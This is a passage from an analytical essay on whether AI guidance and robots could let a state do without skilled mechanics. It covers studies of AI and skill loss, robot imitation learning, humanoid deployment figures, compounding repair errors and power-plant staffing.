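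AI doesn't always have this effect. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed the experiments and found results in both directions:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students an AI tutor for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did no detectable harm in the exam.
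- Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people, and AI help lowered their later unaided performance. The damage was greatest among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.
- Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision. Those who had used AI scored *higher* without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and kept most of the gain a week later.

People seem to learn when they do the thinking and AI explains or checks, but not when AI does the thinking. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to get either hints or answers, but in most of the other trials people chose how to use the AI, and keener learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

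A state that wanted to keep producing experts could therefore set up its AI systems to teach. But a plant manager with a stopped turbine wants the answer immediately. Fan also cautions that nobody has measured the effect across a whole population. Companies record what people produce with AI, but not what the same people could do without it.

### Novices who work with AI guidance

If AI guidance is good enough, a novice might not need to learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared customer-support agents who had an AI assistant with agents at the same company who hadn't received it yet. Novices and less skilled agents gained the most. They also stayed faster during outages of the assistant, so they must have learned something from it. This is encouraging for a ruler short of trained staff, but support agents work with words, which language models supply best.

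Laboratory work is closer to repair, because it needs steady hands, unfamiliar equipment and many steps in the right order. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out a set of hands-on biology procedures in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had no help from other people. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

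Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core procedures. The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In one routine procedure, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, where 55% did. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

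AI was most useful where participants needed clear steps to follow. It was much less useful for choosing materials, because the models often picked the wrong ones. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Polanyi and Collins would probably have expected novices to want to watch somebody do the job even when they had written advice from AI.

The trial probably understates what a ruler could get from AI-directed labor today. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and should now make fewer mistakes like the wrong choices of materials. The participants also had to type their questions and upload photographs, whereas Cotra imagined an AI system that would see through a worker's camera and warn the worker before a mistake. A power company could also give its AI system manuals and past repair records, while these novices started with only a goal. However, the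 laboratory's equipment worked, whereas a repairer has to find out what is broken.

Bainbridge objected that if an operator only carries out the computer's instructions, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable device. In 1983 this was a good argument about valves and switches, which motors can move. It doesn't yet apply to a cramped pump housing that no robot can reach into, where a person may be the best option. Bainbridge also pointed out that people who follow advice get no practice in working things out, which is still true. Bainbridge thought it made little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a problem.

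### If machines also handle the faults

These worries about lost skill apply only if people will have to take over at some point. If machines also handle the faults, the skill can fade harmlessly. Elevators once had attendants who stopped the car level with each floor. Automatic controls replaced them, and nobody keeps attendants in practice in case the controls fail.

Bainbridge accepted part of this. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any operator, and Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to those, whatever it cost. Bainbridge also predicted that automated systems would always involve people substantially, because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and because the public would not accept dangerous plants without people in them. Both reasons carry less weight for a ruler who cares more about control than about money or public opinion.

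Elevators still need mechanics, though, and when machines can handle only some faults, the remaining ones become harder for people. Suppose a plant has 100 faults a year and a crew of ten. If machines handle 90% of the faults, each worker handles about one a year. If machines handle 99.9%, the crew handles one fault every ten years, and each worker would handle an average of one a century.

The plant may still be better off with automation. If the crew fixes ten faults a year in 10 hours each, the plant loses 100 hours a year. If automation cuts this to one fault in ten years, and the out-of-practice crew needs 500 hours to fix it, the plant loses an average of only 50 hours a year. But it loses those 500 hours all at once, and a city that tolerates ten 10-hour outages a year might not tolerate three weeks without power. Bainbridge's argument therefore gives a reason to expect rarer and longer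 failures, but it doesn't show that automation makes a system less reliable overall.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. An organization uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find them unaided. The better the checker, the less the staff's skill adds while the checker is working, so the organization spends less on that skill even though it foresees the consequences. In one numerical example, an organization with a poor checker catches 86.8% of errors normally and 75% when the checker first fails, while one with an excellent checker catches 99.3% and 21.5%. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, but they show that an organization can lose the skill it needs when the checker fails without anyone being careless.

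An automated state could also suffer many such failures at once. If copies of one AI system run every plant, a flaw in that system or an attack on it could disable every copy on the same day, and the state would need far more experts than it does for routine faults.

A ruler can pay to keep a reserve of practiced people. Gan and Gan report that American rules require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. But people can practice this way only if the plant still has work for them to do or there is a good simulator.

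The need for a reserve disappears only once robots can repair unforeseen faults, and Bainbridge's argument can't tell anyone when that will be.

### How many experts, and how scarce

AI guidance probably reduces the number of experts needed for routine work, since one expert with good software could support many novices. The remaining experts would handle unusual faults, but the studies of pilots suggest that diagnosing those faults is the first skill to fade without practice.

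Routine work is also how people become experts. Fan cites economists who argue that automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors pick up tacit knowledge. Fan also cites early studies that found companies hired fewer juniors after adopting AI. Experts then become scarce if their number falls faster than the need for them. Suppose a state needs 1,000 experts, has exactly that many, trains no more, and loses 3% of them each year. After ten years it has about 737. If better AI has cut the need by 5% a year, the state needs only about 599 and has more than enough. If AI has cut it by 1% a year, the state needs about 904 and is about 167 short.

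A ruler who notices a shortage can start training people, but new trainees are no help until they are ready. Gan and Gan give a formula for the reserve that an organization must hold in the meantime:

$$K_0 = \frac{K}{(1-d)^{L-1}}$$

Here $K$ is the amount of skill an organization needs at all times, $d$ is the share of skill it loses in each period, and $L$ is the number of periods before new training takes effect. If it loses 10% a year and training takes four years, it must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. An organization that has cut its staff to the minimum would fall short in the first year.

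AI guidance also changes which workers a ruler depends on. A novice who follows spoken instructions is easy to replace, but it is very hard to replace one of the last people able to diagnose a turbine that the AI system has misjudged. If AI guides most of the work and few newcomers learn to work without it, a ruler will depend on fewer skilled people than today and will need longer to replace any of them.

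## How robots learn manual work from human demonstrations

An AI system that knows everything a mechanic knows still needs a body that can do the work. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had spent far longer refining perception and movement than abstract reasoning, so seeing and moving feel effortless to us even though they are very complicated.

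Engineers got around Polanyi's paradox by training software on examples, and they are now trying the same approach with manual work. In imitation learning, they train a robot's control software to reproduce recorded human actions. How well this can work is limited by the recordings, which are incomplete.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks these demonstrations leave out the most important thing, the sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. When researchers numbed a person's fingertips, picking up and lighting a match took about four times as long, although the person could still see the match.

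Robots lack both this sense of touch and the data to train it. Speech and image recognition software learned from recordings that engineers had known how to make for decades. Brooks argues that engineers have no comparable tradition of recording touch, which video does not capture.

Other sensors may substitute for touch. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built a model whose only sensory inputs are camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots running this model peel vegetables, make espresso and fold cardboard boxes with simple two-jawed grippers instead of hands. Cameras on the robots' wrists provide a close view of whatever the grippers are holding.

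Joint positions also carry some information about force. These robots use a standard controller, which pushes each joint toward a target position roughly according to the rule

$$\tau = k_p(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau$ is the turning force on the joint, $q$ its position, $\dot{q}$ its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. If a stuck lid stops the arm, the joint stays short of its target, and the size of the gap shows roughly how hard the arm is pushing. But friction in the gears hides small forces, and the gap can't show that a screw has begun to slip in the gripper's jaws.

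Robot makers can also add touch sensors. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, credits sensors in the robot's hands and cameras in its palms for new abilities, such as picking out single pills and pushing a set volume from a syringe. These are the company's own demonstrations, but they suggest that the missing sensors are easier to supply than the missing data. Brooks's argument looks wrong for household tasks in which the robot can see what matters, but it is stronger for a bolt at the back of a pump housing, where a mechanic works by feel.

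### Three ways to record a person

In **teleoperation**, a person controls each of a robot's movements from a distance. The recording contains what the robot's cameras saw, how its joints moved, and touch readings if it has the sensors, so nobody has to convert the data for the robot. But the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, so the recordings show people working without the sense that Brooks considers essential. Each hour of data also takes up an hour of a robot's time.

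**Hand-held grippers** let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the job with a gripper that resembles the robot's and tracks its own movement. The person feels some of the resistance through the tool, but the recording contains no forces unless the gripper has a force sensor. According to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), such devices also get in the way and make it hard to work naturally.

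**Head cameras** interfere least and are the only one of the three that could plausibly record a mechanic's whole working day, but they also miss the most. Kareer and colleagues filmed people with a phone on the head and a small camera on each wrist, then used software to estimate the positions of 17 points on each hand. The estimates were off by an average of 29 millimeters on the team's own test footage. The researchers did not try to estimate how far the hand was open, and left the model to learn about gripping from robot data. Video also does not record force directly.

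An error of three centimeters doesn't matter much for showing a robot which drawer to open, but it is larger than most bolts.

### From recordings to movements

Developers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They don't start from nothing. π0.7 began as a model with about four billion adjustable numbers that had already learned to interpret pictures and text. Physical Intelligence added a smaller network to produce movements. Training adjusts the numbers, $\theta$, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

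$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $o$ stands for the robot's recent camera images and joint positions, $C$ for the instruction, and $a$ for the next series of movements. π0.7 predicts 50 small movements at a time, which is one second of action on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model predicts again from the latest camera images.

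π0.7 starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds until they form one plausible movement. This keeps it from simply averaging what people did. If half of them picked up a box by its left edge and half by its right, the average would be a grasp in the middle that nobody used.

A robot that only imitates has trouble recovering from mistakes. A small error puts it in a position that skilled people rarely get into, so it has few examples to follow and its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore let the robot work until it makes a mistake, have a person take over, and add the person's correction to the training data. They can also look for recoveries in the original recordings. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes discarding slow and failed demonstrations but keeping those in which people corrected themselves.

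Ai and colleagues also keep failed attempts in the training data. People score each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. When the robot is working, it is told to perform at quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, models trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality demonstrations, while models trained without the labels could get worse.

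The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task many times and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. This can make a robot faster or more reliable than its teachers. Physical Intelligence used it to train separate specialist models for laundry, espresso making and box folding, then included those models' attempts in the training data for π0.7, a single general model. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates and was faster at the harder laundry task and at box folding.

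### What the experiments found

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had supplied no laundry data, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert teleoperators who were also new to folding shirts with these arms managed 80.6%. They made only three attempts each, without practice, and people folding shirts with their own hands would hardly ever fail. The model has caught up with people who are working through a clumsy robot.

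A person can also talk π0.7 through a job. Without help, it could not complete long tasks that were missing from its robot data, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. It did much better when someone gave it one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer." The researchers then trained a second model on those instructions, and it could direct the robot about as well as the person had, without anyone demonstrating the new movements. A mechanic might be able to teach a robot some jobs this way if the robot could already perform the individual movements. Ai and colleagues caution that their dataset is so large that nobody can be sure which tasks are new to the model.

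Video of people is much cheaper than teleoperation, so it matters whether robots can learn from it. Kareer and colleagues, who did their work at the same company with an earlier model, π0.5, found that they can, but only after broad training on robots. They added a few hours of human video to models that had seen different amounts of robot data. Models with none of the robot data, or a quarter of its variety, gained nothing. The model with the full range gained a great deal on most tasks:

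| Task shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |

Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials, so the last gain could be partly luck. In the table-clearing task, human video cut reasoning errors, such as putting an object in the wrong place, from 39% to 13%. Fumbles and missed grasps stayed about as common, at 61% before and 65% after. The robots did get better at handling eggs, but overall they learned mainly what to do from the video, and the researchers leave the transfer of dexterity to future work.

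The largest comparison of training data is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from the Toyota Research Institute. The researchers trained 89 versions of a robot model on different mixtures of data, about 4,000 hours in all, and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Data from other kinds of robots, ordinary pictures with text, and written descriptions of what people were doing in videos all improved performance on unseen tasks. Converting the movements in the videos into codes for the model to predict helped only when robot data were scarce. None of the added data made a significant difference on tasks the robots had already practiced.

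These results give some support to Cotra's view that control software is the main limit, because a better general understanding of pictures and language made the same arms more useful. They don't show that this understanding can make up for poor robot hands, since most of the tests involved picking up and placing objects.

Lin and colleagues also tried three longer jobs, which averaged 13 steps and 93 seconds and included capping bottles and putting a wine glass in a rack. After 200 demonstrations of each, their best model completed 90.2% of the work on average. This score includes partly finished jobs, so the share of jobs done perfectly must have been lower. At 93 seconds each, 200 demonstrations take only about five hours to record. Models with less varied training often failed at precise movements like lining up the cap with the bottle.

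### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An otherwise identical model that had not trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behavior, succeeded in 9%.

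腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a room counted as tidied only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that any intervention by a person for safety counted as a failure. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video of the robots at work.

But the robots had already learned these three tasks elsewhere. The test shows that they could cope with new rooms, beds and towels, but it doesn't show that they could do new jobs. Even their ability to cope with new settings is disputed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalize at all.

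The 9% is also a weak baseline, because the comparison model started from random numbers. Figure's previous model, like π0.7, started from a model already trained on pictures and text. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no early training, but not how much it adds to the usual starting point. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that Figure says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

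### Who supplies the demonstrations

All these methods need a lot of human labor. Physical Intelligence's ten expert teleoperators averaged 375 hours of experience and all ranked in the top 2% of its operators, which implies that the company has had at least 500 operators. Other people label the recordings, and the company thanks the technicians who maintain and repair the robots in both of its papers.

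In China, local governments help pay for this work. Reuters reported in May 2025 on a Shanghai warehouse where the robot maker AgiBot had people spend 17 hours a day steering dozens of humanoid robots through tasks such as folding T-shirts, making sandwiches and opening doors. The city provided the building rent-free. Filming people as they do tasks themselves costs less because it needs no robots. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times described workers in southern India who folded towels hundreds of times a day with cameras on their foreheads.

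Figure is collecting video on a much larger scale. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes, to film people going about their lives. A robot learned from this footage alone to walk through cluttered rooms to a place that someone named, but not to handle objects. 腾讯科技 reports that by September 2026 Index was growing by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock.

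A state could do the same at its power plants by ordering every mechanic to wear a camera. It would soon have thousands of hours of footage of real repairs, and none of these datasets seems to contain much of that. But mechanics who didn't want to be replaced could keep their work out of the camera's view.

### How far this reaches into repair

None of these 2026 experiments involved a broken machine. The nearest evidence on repair comes from assembly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had robots practice jobs such as pushing a memory module into a computer's circuit board and fitting a timing belt. A person corrected the robots as they practiced. Most jobs took one to two and a half hours of practice, after which the robots almost always succeeded. Robots can therefore learn precise work, but these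 robots learned one job at a time, with undamaged parts, and were free to fail repeatedly as they learned.

A repair robot would often lack all three advantages. Folding a shirt leaves room for error. Ai and colleagues gave credit for a fold whose edge lay within 5 inches of the right line, though full marks also required a neat result. Repairing a worn thread or a corroded flange requires far more accuracy, and no two are worn in quite the same way. The robot would also have too few demonstrations of how to repair rare faults.

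The shortage is less serious if unusual repairs consist mostly of ordinary movements. Removing a cover, disconnecting a cable and undoing bolts are much the same whatever the fault, and π0.7 can combine familiar movements into new tasks when someone tells it the order. An AI system that had diagnosed the fault could supply those instructions. The robot would then be short of examples only for the movements specific to that fault.

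Chaining movements together is risky, however. Suppose a repair has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time. It gets through all ten without a failure only 35% of the time. If failed attempts do no harm, it can simply try again until it succeeds, as a robot that drops a towel can. But suppose that one failure in ten breaks something. Then each attempt has a 90% chance of success, a 9% chance of harmless failure and a 1% chance of damage. Even with unlimited retries, the share of repairs that end without damage is

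$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.01}\right)^{10} \approx 0.90$$

About one repair in ten would cause new damage. That might be acceptable for a cheap pump with a spare beside it, but not for a large turbine. How often a robot breaks things therefore matters more to a ruler than how often it succeeds at the first attempt, but most of these experiments measured only success. Practicing on scrapped machines would help, because the robot's mistakes would do little harm there.

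A robot that can't do a repair alone can still be useful to a ruler if a person operates it. Salvador reports that 1X, another maker of humanoids, will let owners of its home robot schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. If this worked for repairs, a ruler could keep a few trusted mechanics in one guarded building and have them work on machines all over the country. The state would still depend on those mechanics, and they would have to find faults without being able to feel them.

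## How many robots do paid work, and how reliably

A robot that folds shirts in a laboratory may still be too slow, expensive or fragile for anyone to pay for its work. The market research company IDC reports in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that robot makers shipped more than 18,000 humanoids in 2025, and that Chinese companies made about 95% of them. IDC found that more than 85% of the shipments went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

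凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that, by IDC's count, nearly 25,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 69% went to research, education, exhibitions and government data-collection centers, down from 83.8% in 2025.

The remaining 31% is about 7,700 robots. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, describes this share as real-world work, but it seems to include small robots that people bought as companions for themselves or their children. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) uses narrower categories and reports that, of just over 22,000 robots, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 together.

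Even the shipment totals are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100 for the same six months and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000.

A robot that a factory has bought may be idle or on trial. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working. Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, is more optimistic and attributes about half of China's demand for humanoids in 2026 to factories. On any of these figures, humanoids are a tiny workforce even for one country.

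Chinese makers built about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (IDC, 2026) reports that American makers still depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earth materials. IDC doesn't expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028. For now, a ruler outside China who replaced mechanics with humanoids would depend on Chinese factories instead.

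### The best-documented jobs

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility, has one of the longest records of paid work. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since GXO signed a commercial agreement in June 2024.

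That is a small number for a large warehouse, about 120 totes a day if spread over the 28 months to October 2026. The true rate may be much higher, because GXO was still giving the same round figure that month and may not have updated it. Agility's investor slides list three robots at the site, but neither company has said how many hours the robots worked.

Digit also moves totes for Schaeffler, which makes bearings and car parts. According to Sellers, Agility reported in a securities filing that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's plants with roughly 98% operational accuracy. Nexithon Technologies instead attributes the 98% to Digit's work at GXO, and quotes Agility's qualification that it applies "while on-task," so time when the robot is stopped might not lower the figure.

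The business is still tiny. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, less than the roughly $500,000 it charges an employer for a trial. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said GXO had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. But GXO has agreed to put Agility's Digit robots in two more warehouses from early 2027, which suggests they have not caused much trouble.

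BMW used an earlier model of Figure's humanoid, the Figure 02, for 11 months at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build over 30,000 cars. Figure then retired them. BMW is now testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig and describes such robots as a supplement to its existing automation.

Some Chinese trials reportedly had better results over much shorter periods. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight AgiBot robots that loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet production line around the clock from June 23 to 28. AgiBot says they distinguished good products from bad ones with 100% success. Nexithon Technologies mentions an eight-hour trial in which a robot from another company, PIABOT, completed 2,283 tasks without an error.

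Tesla has no comparable record yet. It began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in October that output would rise slowly at first, and that sales to other companies would begin around the end of 2027.

In all of these jobs, robots move or load the same kinds of objects in a place that people have arranged for them. None of the robots is used to find out why a machine has stopped.

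### Batteries, breakdowns and missing figures

Estimates of how long Digit runs on its battery differ widely. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, gives an operating time of 16 hours. Sacra's investor profile, *Agility Robotics*, gives two to three hours of heavy use, or up to eight hours of lighter work. The 16-hour figure might include pauses for charging.

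Short battery life mostly adds cost, because an owner can buy more robots and charge them in turn. Some humanoids also have batteries that can be swapped during a job. The problem is more serious at a failed power station, where the robots would need a backup supply to charge from before they could repair anything.

Wear is harder to judge. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours for all its robots combined. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, by the market research seller New Market Pitch, estimates that about 75 Digits are in use, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. If 75 robots shared the hours equally, each would have run for about 870 hours, or about five weeks of continuous use.

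Some robots have probably run for much longer. New Market Pitch reports that Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, has used Digits for eight-hour shifts every day since early 2025. A single robot could have worked more than 2,000 hours there by mid-2026, unless Agility kept replacing the robots. That would be encouraging, but there is no public figure for Digit's uptime or for the share of its tasks that need a person. Its mean time between failures and mean time to repair aren't public either, so nobody outside the company can calculate its availability.

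AgiBot's trial can't fill this gap because no robot in it ran for more than six days. Even the robot Lee imagined, whose elbow motor wears out after a week, could have run that long without failing.

Companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to publicize long breakdowns, so published success rates are probably better than those of a typical deployment. These rates also go out of date quickly, because a software update can improve every robot already sold. AgiBot says its first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks, so a count of working robots from 2026 could be a very poor guide to the number in 2028.

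Software can make a robot move more gently, but it can't stop a gear from wearing out. Breakdown records would therefore stay useful for longer than records of success rates, and they are the records a ruler planning to do without mechanics would most need.

### What 98% accuracy means for a repair

Robots that move 25,000 totes with 98% accuracy leave 500 exceptions for people to handle. This is tolerable in a warehouse. If a person needs 20 seconds to move a tote by hand and two minutes to sort out one that the robot has dropped or missed, moving all the totes by hand would take about 139 hours, while handling the exceptions would take about 17. The robots save most of the labor, but someone still has to be within reach because one tote in 50, on average, has a problem.

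Repairs are less forgiving because errors compound from step to step. With a success rate of $p$ per step, a robot gets through $n$ independent steps without an error in a share $p^n$ of repairs:

| Success rate per step | 20-step repair without an error | 50-step repair without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

To complete 98% of 50-step repairs without an error, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.96% per step, or one error in roughly 2,500 steps.

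This calculation depends on what counts as a step. Moving a tote involves walking up to it, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it and putting it down. If those are five steps, a 98% success rate per tote implies about 99.6% per step, and the robot would complete a 50-step repair without an error about 82% of the time. But undoing a corroded bolt is harder than gripping a plastic tote with handles, so the success rate per step of a real repair could easily be lower.

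Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A robot might complete every step of a repair except removing a seized bolt, and fail at that step however often it tries. If errors are concentrated in a few difficult repairs, robots will complete more of the other repairs without error than the table suggests, but retrying won't help with the difficult ones.

An error need not ruin a repair if the robot detects it and calls for help. If the robot gets each step right 98% of the time, a 50-step repair leads to one call on average. A ruler would still need a skilled person for a typical repair, though perhaps for ten minutes instead of a day. At 99.9% per step, the robot would call once every 20 repairs. Errors that the robot doesn't detect are more dangerous, because a loose bolt may not cause trouble until the machine is running again.

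PIABOT made no errors in 2,283 attempts. When a robot makes no errors in $n$ independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about $3/n$, which here is 0.13%, or one error in about 760 attempts. At that rate, a 50-step repair would go wrong about 6% of the time, even if every step were as easy as the task in the trial.

### Specialized machines with a person nearby

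Most robots that do paid work are not humanoids. IDC counted about 155,000 commercial service robots shipped in 2025, including 84,000 for deliveries and 58,000 for cleaning. That is more than eight times the number of humanoids. IDC's revenue figure implies an average price of about $9,000, compared with nearly $30,000 for a humanoid in early 2026. IDC also found that buyers in China spent 5.74 billion yuan in 2025 on industrial robots that use AI to adapt to their work, including 3.62 billion on conventional industrial robots with AI added.

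Agility itself doesn't expect humanoids to displace these machines. It said in a statement on Business Wire that wheeled mobile robots are better at carrying loads over long distances, while humanoids are better at grasping objects and moving through spaces built for people. The research firm Gartner, which Sellers quotes, thinks purpose-built wheeled robots will outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

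Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and people to do the rest. Lee argues that this could last because a cheap fixed robot paired with a person may outcompete a machine that replaces the person. For example, if a fixed machine handles 95% of the work, one worker can look after 20 of them. If the worker costs $30 an hour and each machine costs $2, the total is $3.50 an hour per machine, including its share of the worker's wages. A humanoid that did the same amount of work without help would have to cost less than that.

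The fixed machine is much cheaper than a humanoid at $18 an hour, the figure Forethought cites for today, but more expensive than one at $1 an hour, which Forethought thinks mass production might achieve. Lee's argument therefore depends on humanoids staying fairly expensive, with repairs and supervision included.

Specialized machines suit routine work better than repair. A company that moves a million identical totes can afford to design a machine for them. It can't afford to design one for a fault that occurs once in ten years, so a general-purpose robot doing repairs would compete mainly with mechanics.

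In this example, getting rid of the last worker saves only $1.50 per machine-hour, so a company has little reason to pay for it. A ruler who fears a strike might gladly pay ten times as much. But if companies stop at 95%, the ruler will also have to pay to develop the technology for the last 5%.

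## Power plants and electricity grids

Electricity companies automated their routine work long before most industries, so they show which workers are still needed when machines do 95% of the work. Many hydroelectric stations run with nobody in the control room, while a large nuclear plant employs hundreds of people.

### How many people each energy source needs

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people work on site at typical American power plants. The last column below divides these figures by average output instead of capacity, because a wind farm produces only about a third of what it could in a constant strong wind.

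| Source | Plant capacity | Staff on site | Staff per 1,000 MW of capacity | Staff per 1,000 MW of average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1,000 MW | 544 | 544 | 584 |
| Coal | 1,000 MW | 143 | 143 | 338 |
| Wind | 300 MW | 14 | 47 | 139 |
| Solar | 50 MW | 1.2 | 24 | 103 |
| Hydro | 100 MW | 3 | 30 | 88 |
| Gas | 600 MW | 25 | 42 | 71 |

These figures leave out workers based elsewhere, such as staff in distant control rooms and contractors who travel between sites to overhaul turbines. The true numbers for wind, solar and hydro could therefore be much higher.

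The table also leaves out fuel workers. The coal plant burns about 2.4 million short tons a year, and Jenson and colleagues estimate that mining and transporting it takes 232 people. The nuclear plant needs only about 20 metric tons of fuel and 106 people to produce it, and the gas plant needs 133 fuel workers. Including these workers, 1,000 MW of average output takes about 890 people for coal, 700 for nuclear and 450 for gas.

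A ruler who replaces coal with nuclear power needs fewer workers in total, but more at the plant itself, and their skills are rarer. In Kemmerer, Wyoming, a coal plant employed about 110 union workers, while the reactor that TerraPower is building nearby will need about 200 permanent staff, according to Utility Dive. The ruler also gains time if miners strike, because a reactor runs for well over a year on one load of fuel, while a coal plant can run only until its stockpile is gone.

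Solar power needs no miners and few people on site, but somebody has to make the panels. Jenson and colleagues cite an official estimate that the United States imported about 88% of its panels in 2022. A state that did the same would depend on foreign factories to add or replace panels, but those already installed would keep working through a trade embargo.

### The work inside a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the minimum crew for American reactors. Its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) traces the present rule to 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A plant with one running reactor must have two senior operators and two other licensed operators on shift. The NRC enforces this strictly, and its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a violation at the H. B. Robinson plant, where all the operators left the area around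 the controls for 5 to 10 seconds.

NRC reviewers normally expect a plant to have enough licensed staff for five crews, or 20 people. That is about 4% of the 544 in the table, so a computer that replaced every control-room operator would leave more than 95% of the jobs.

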